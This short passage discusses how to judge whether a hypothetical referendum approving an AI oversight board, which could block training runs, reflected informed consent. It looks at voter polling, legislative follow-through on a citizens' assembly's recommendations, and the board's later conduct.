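In the week after the referendum, pollsters could ask voters what they thought they had voted for. If most yes voters did not know that the board could block a training run, or thought they were voting about electricity prices, their approval would carry little weight. If the poll also found that 90 per cent of the president's supporters and 10 per cent of his opponents had voted yes, the referendum would mostly have measured the president's popularity.

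Other signs would take longer to appear. The legislature might reject the assembly's main recommendations with only a sentence of explanation for each, or adopt the popular ones and drop the limits on the president's power to dismiss members. The board might start licensing small models after voters were told on the ballot paper that it would leave them alone. Members of the assembly would be well placed to notice this, so the law could provide funding for them to meet again after a year and publish a grade, as the French members did.
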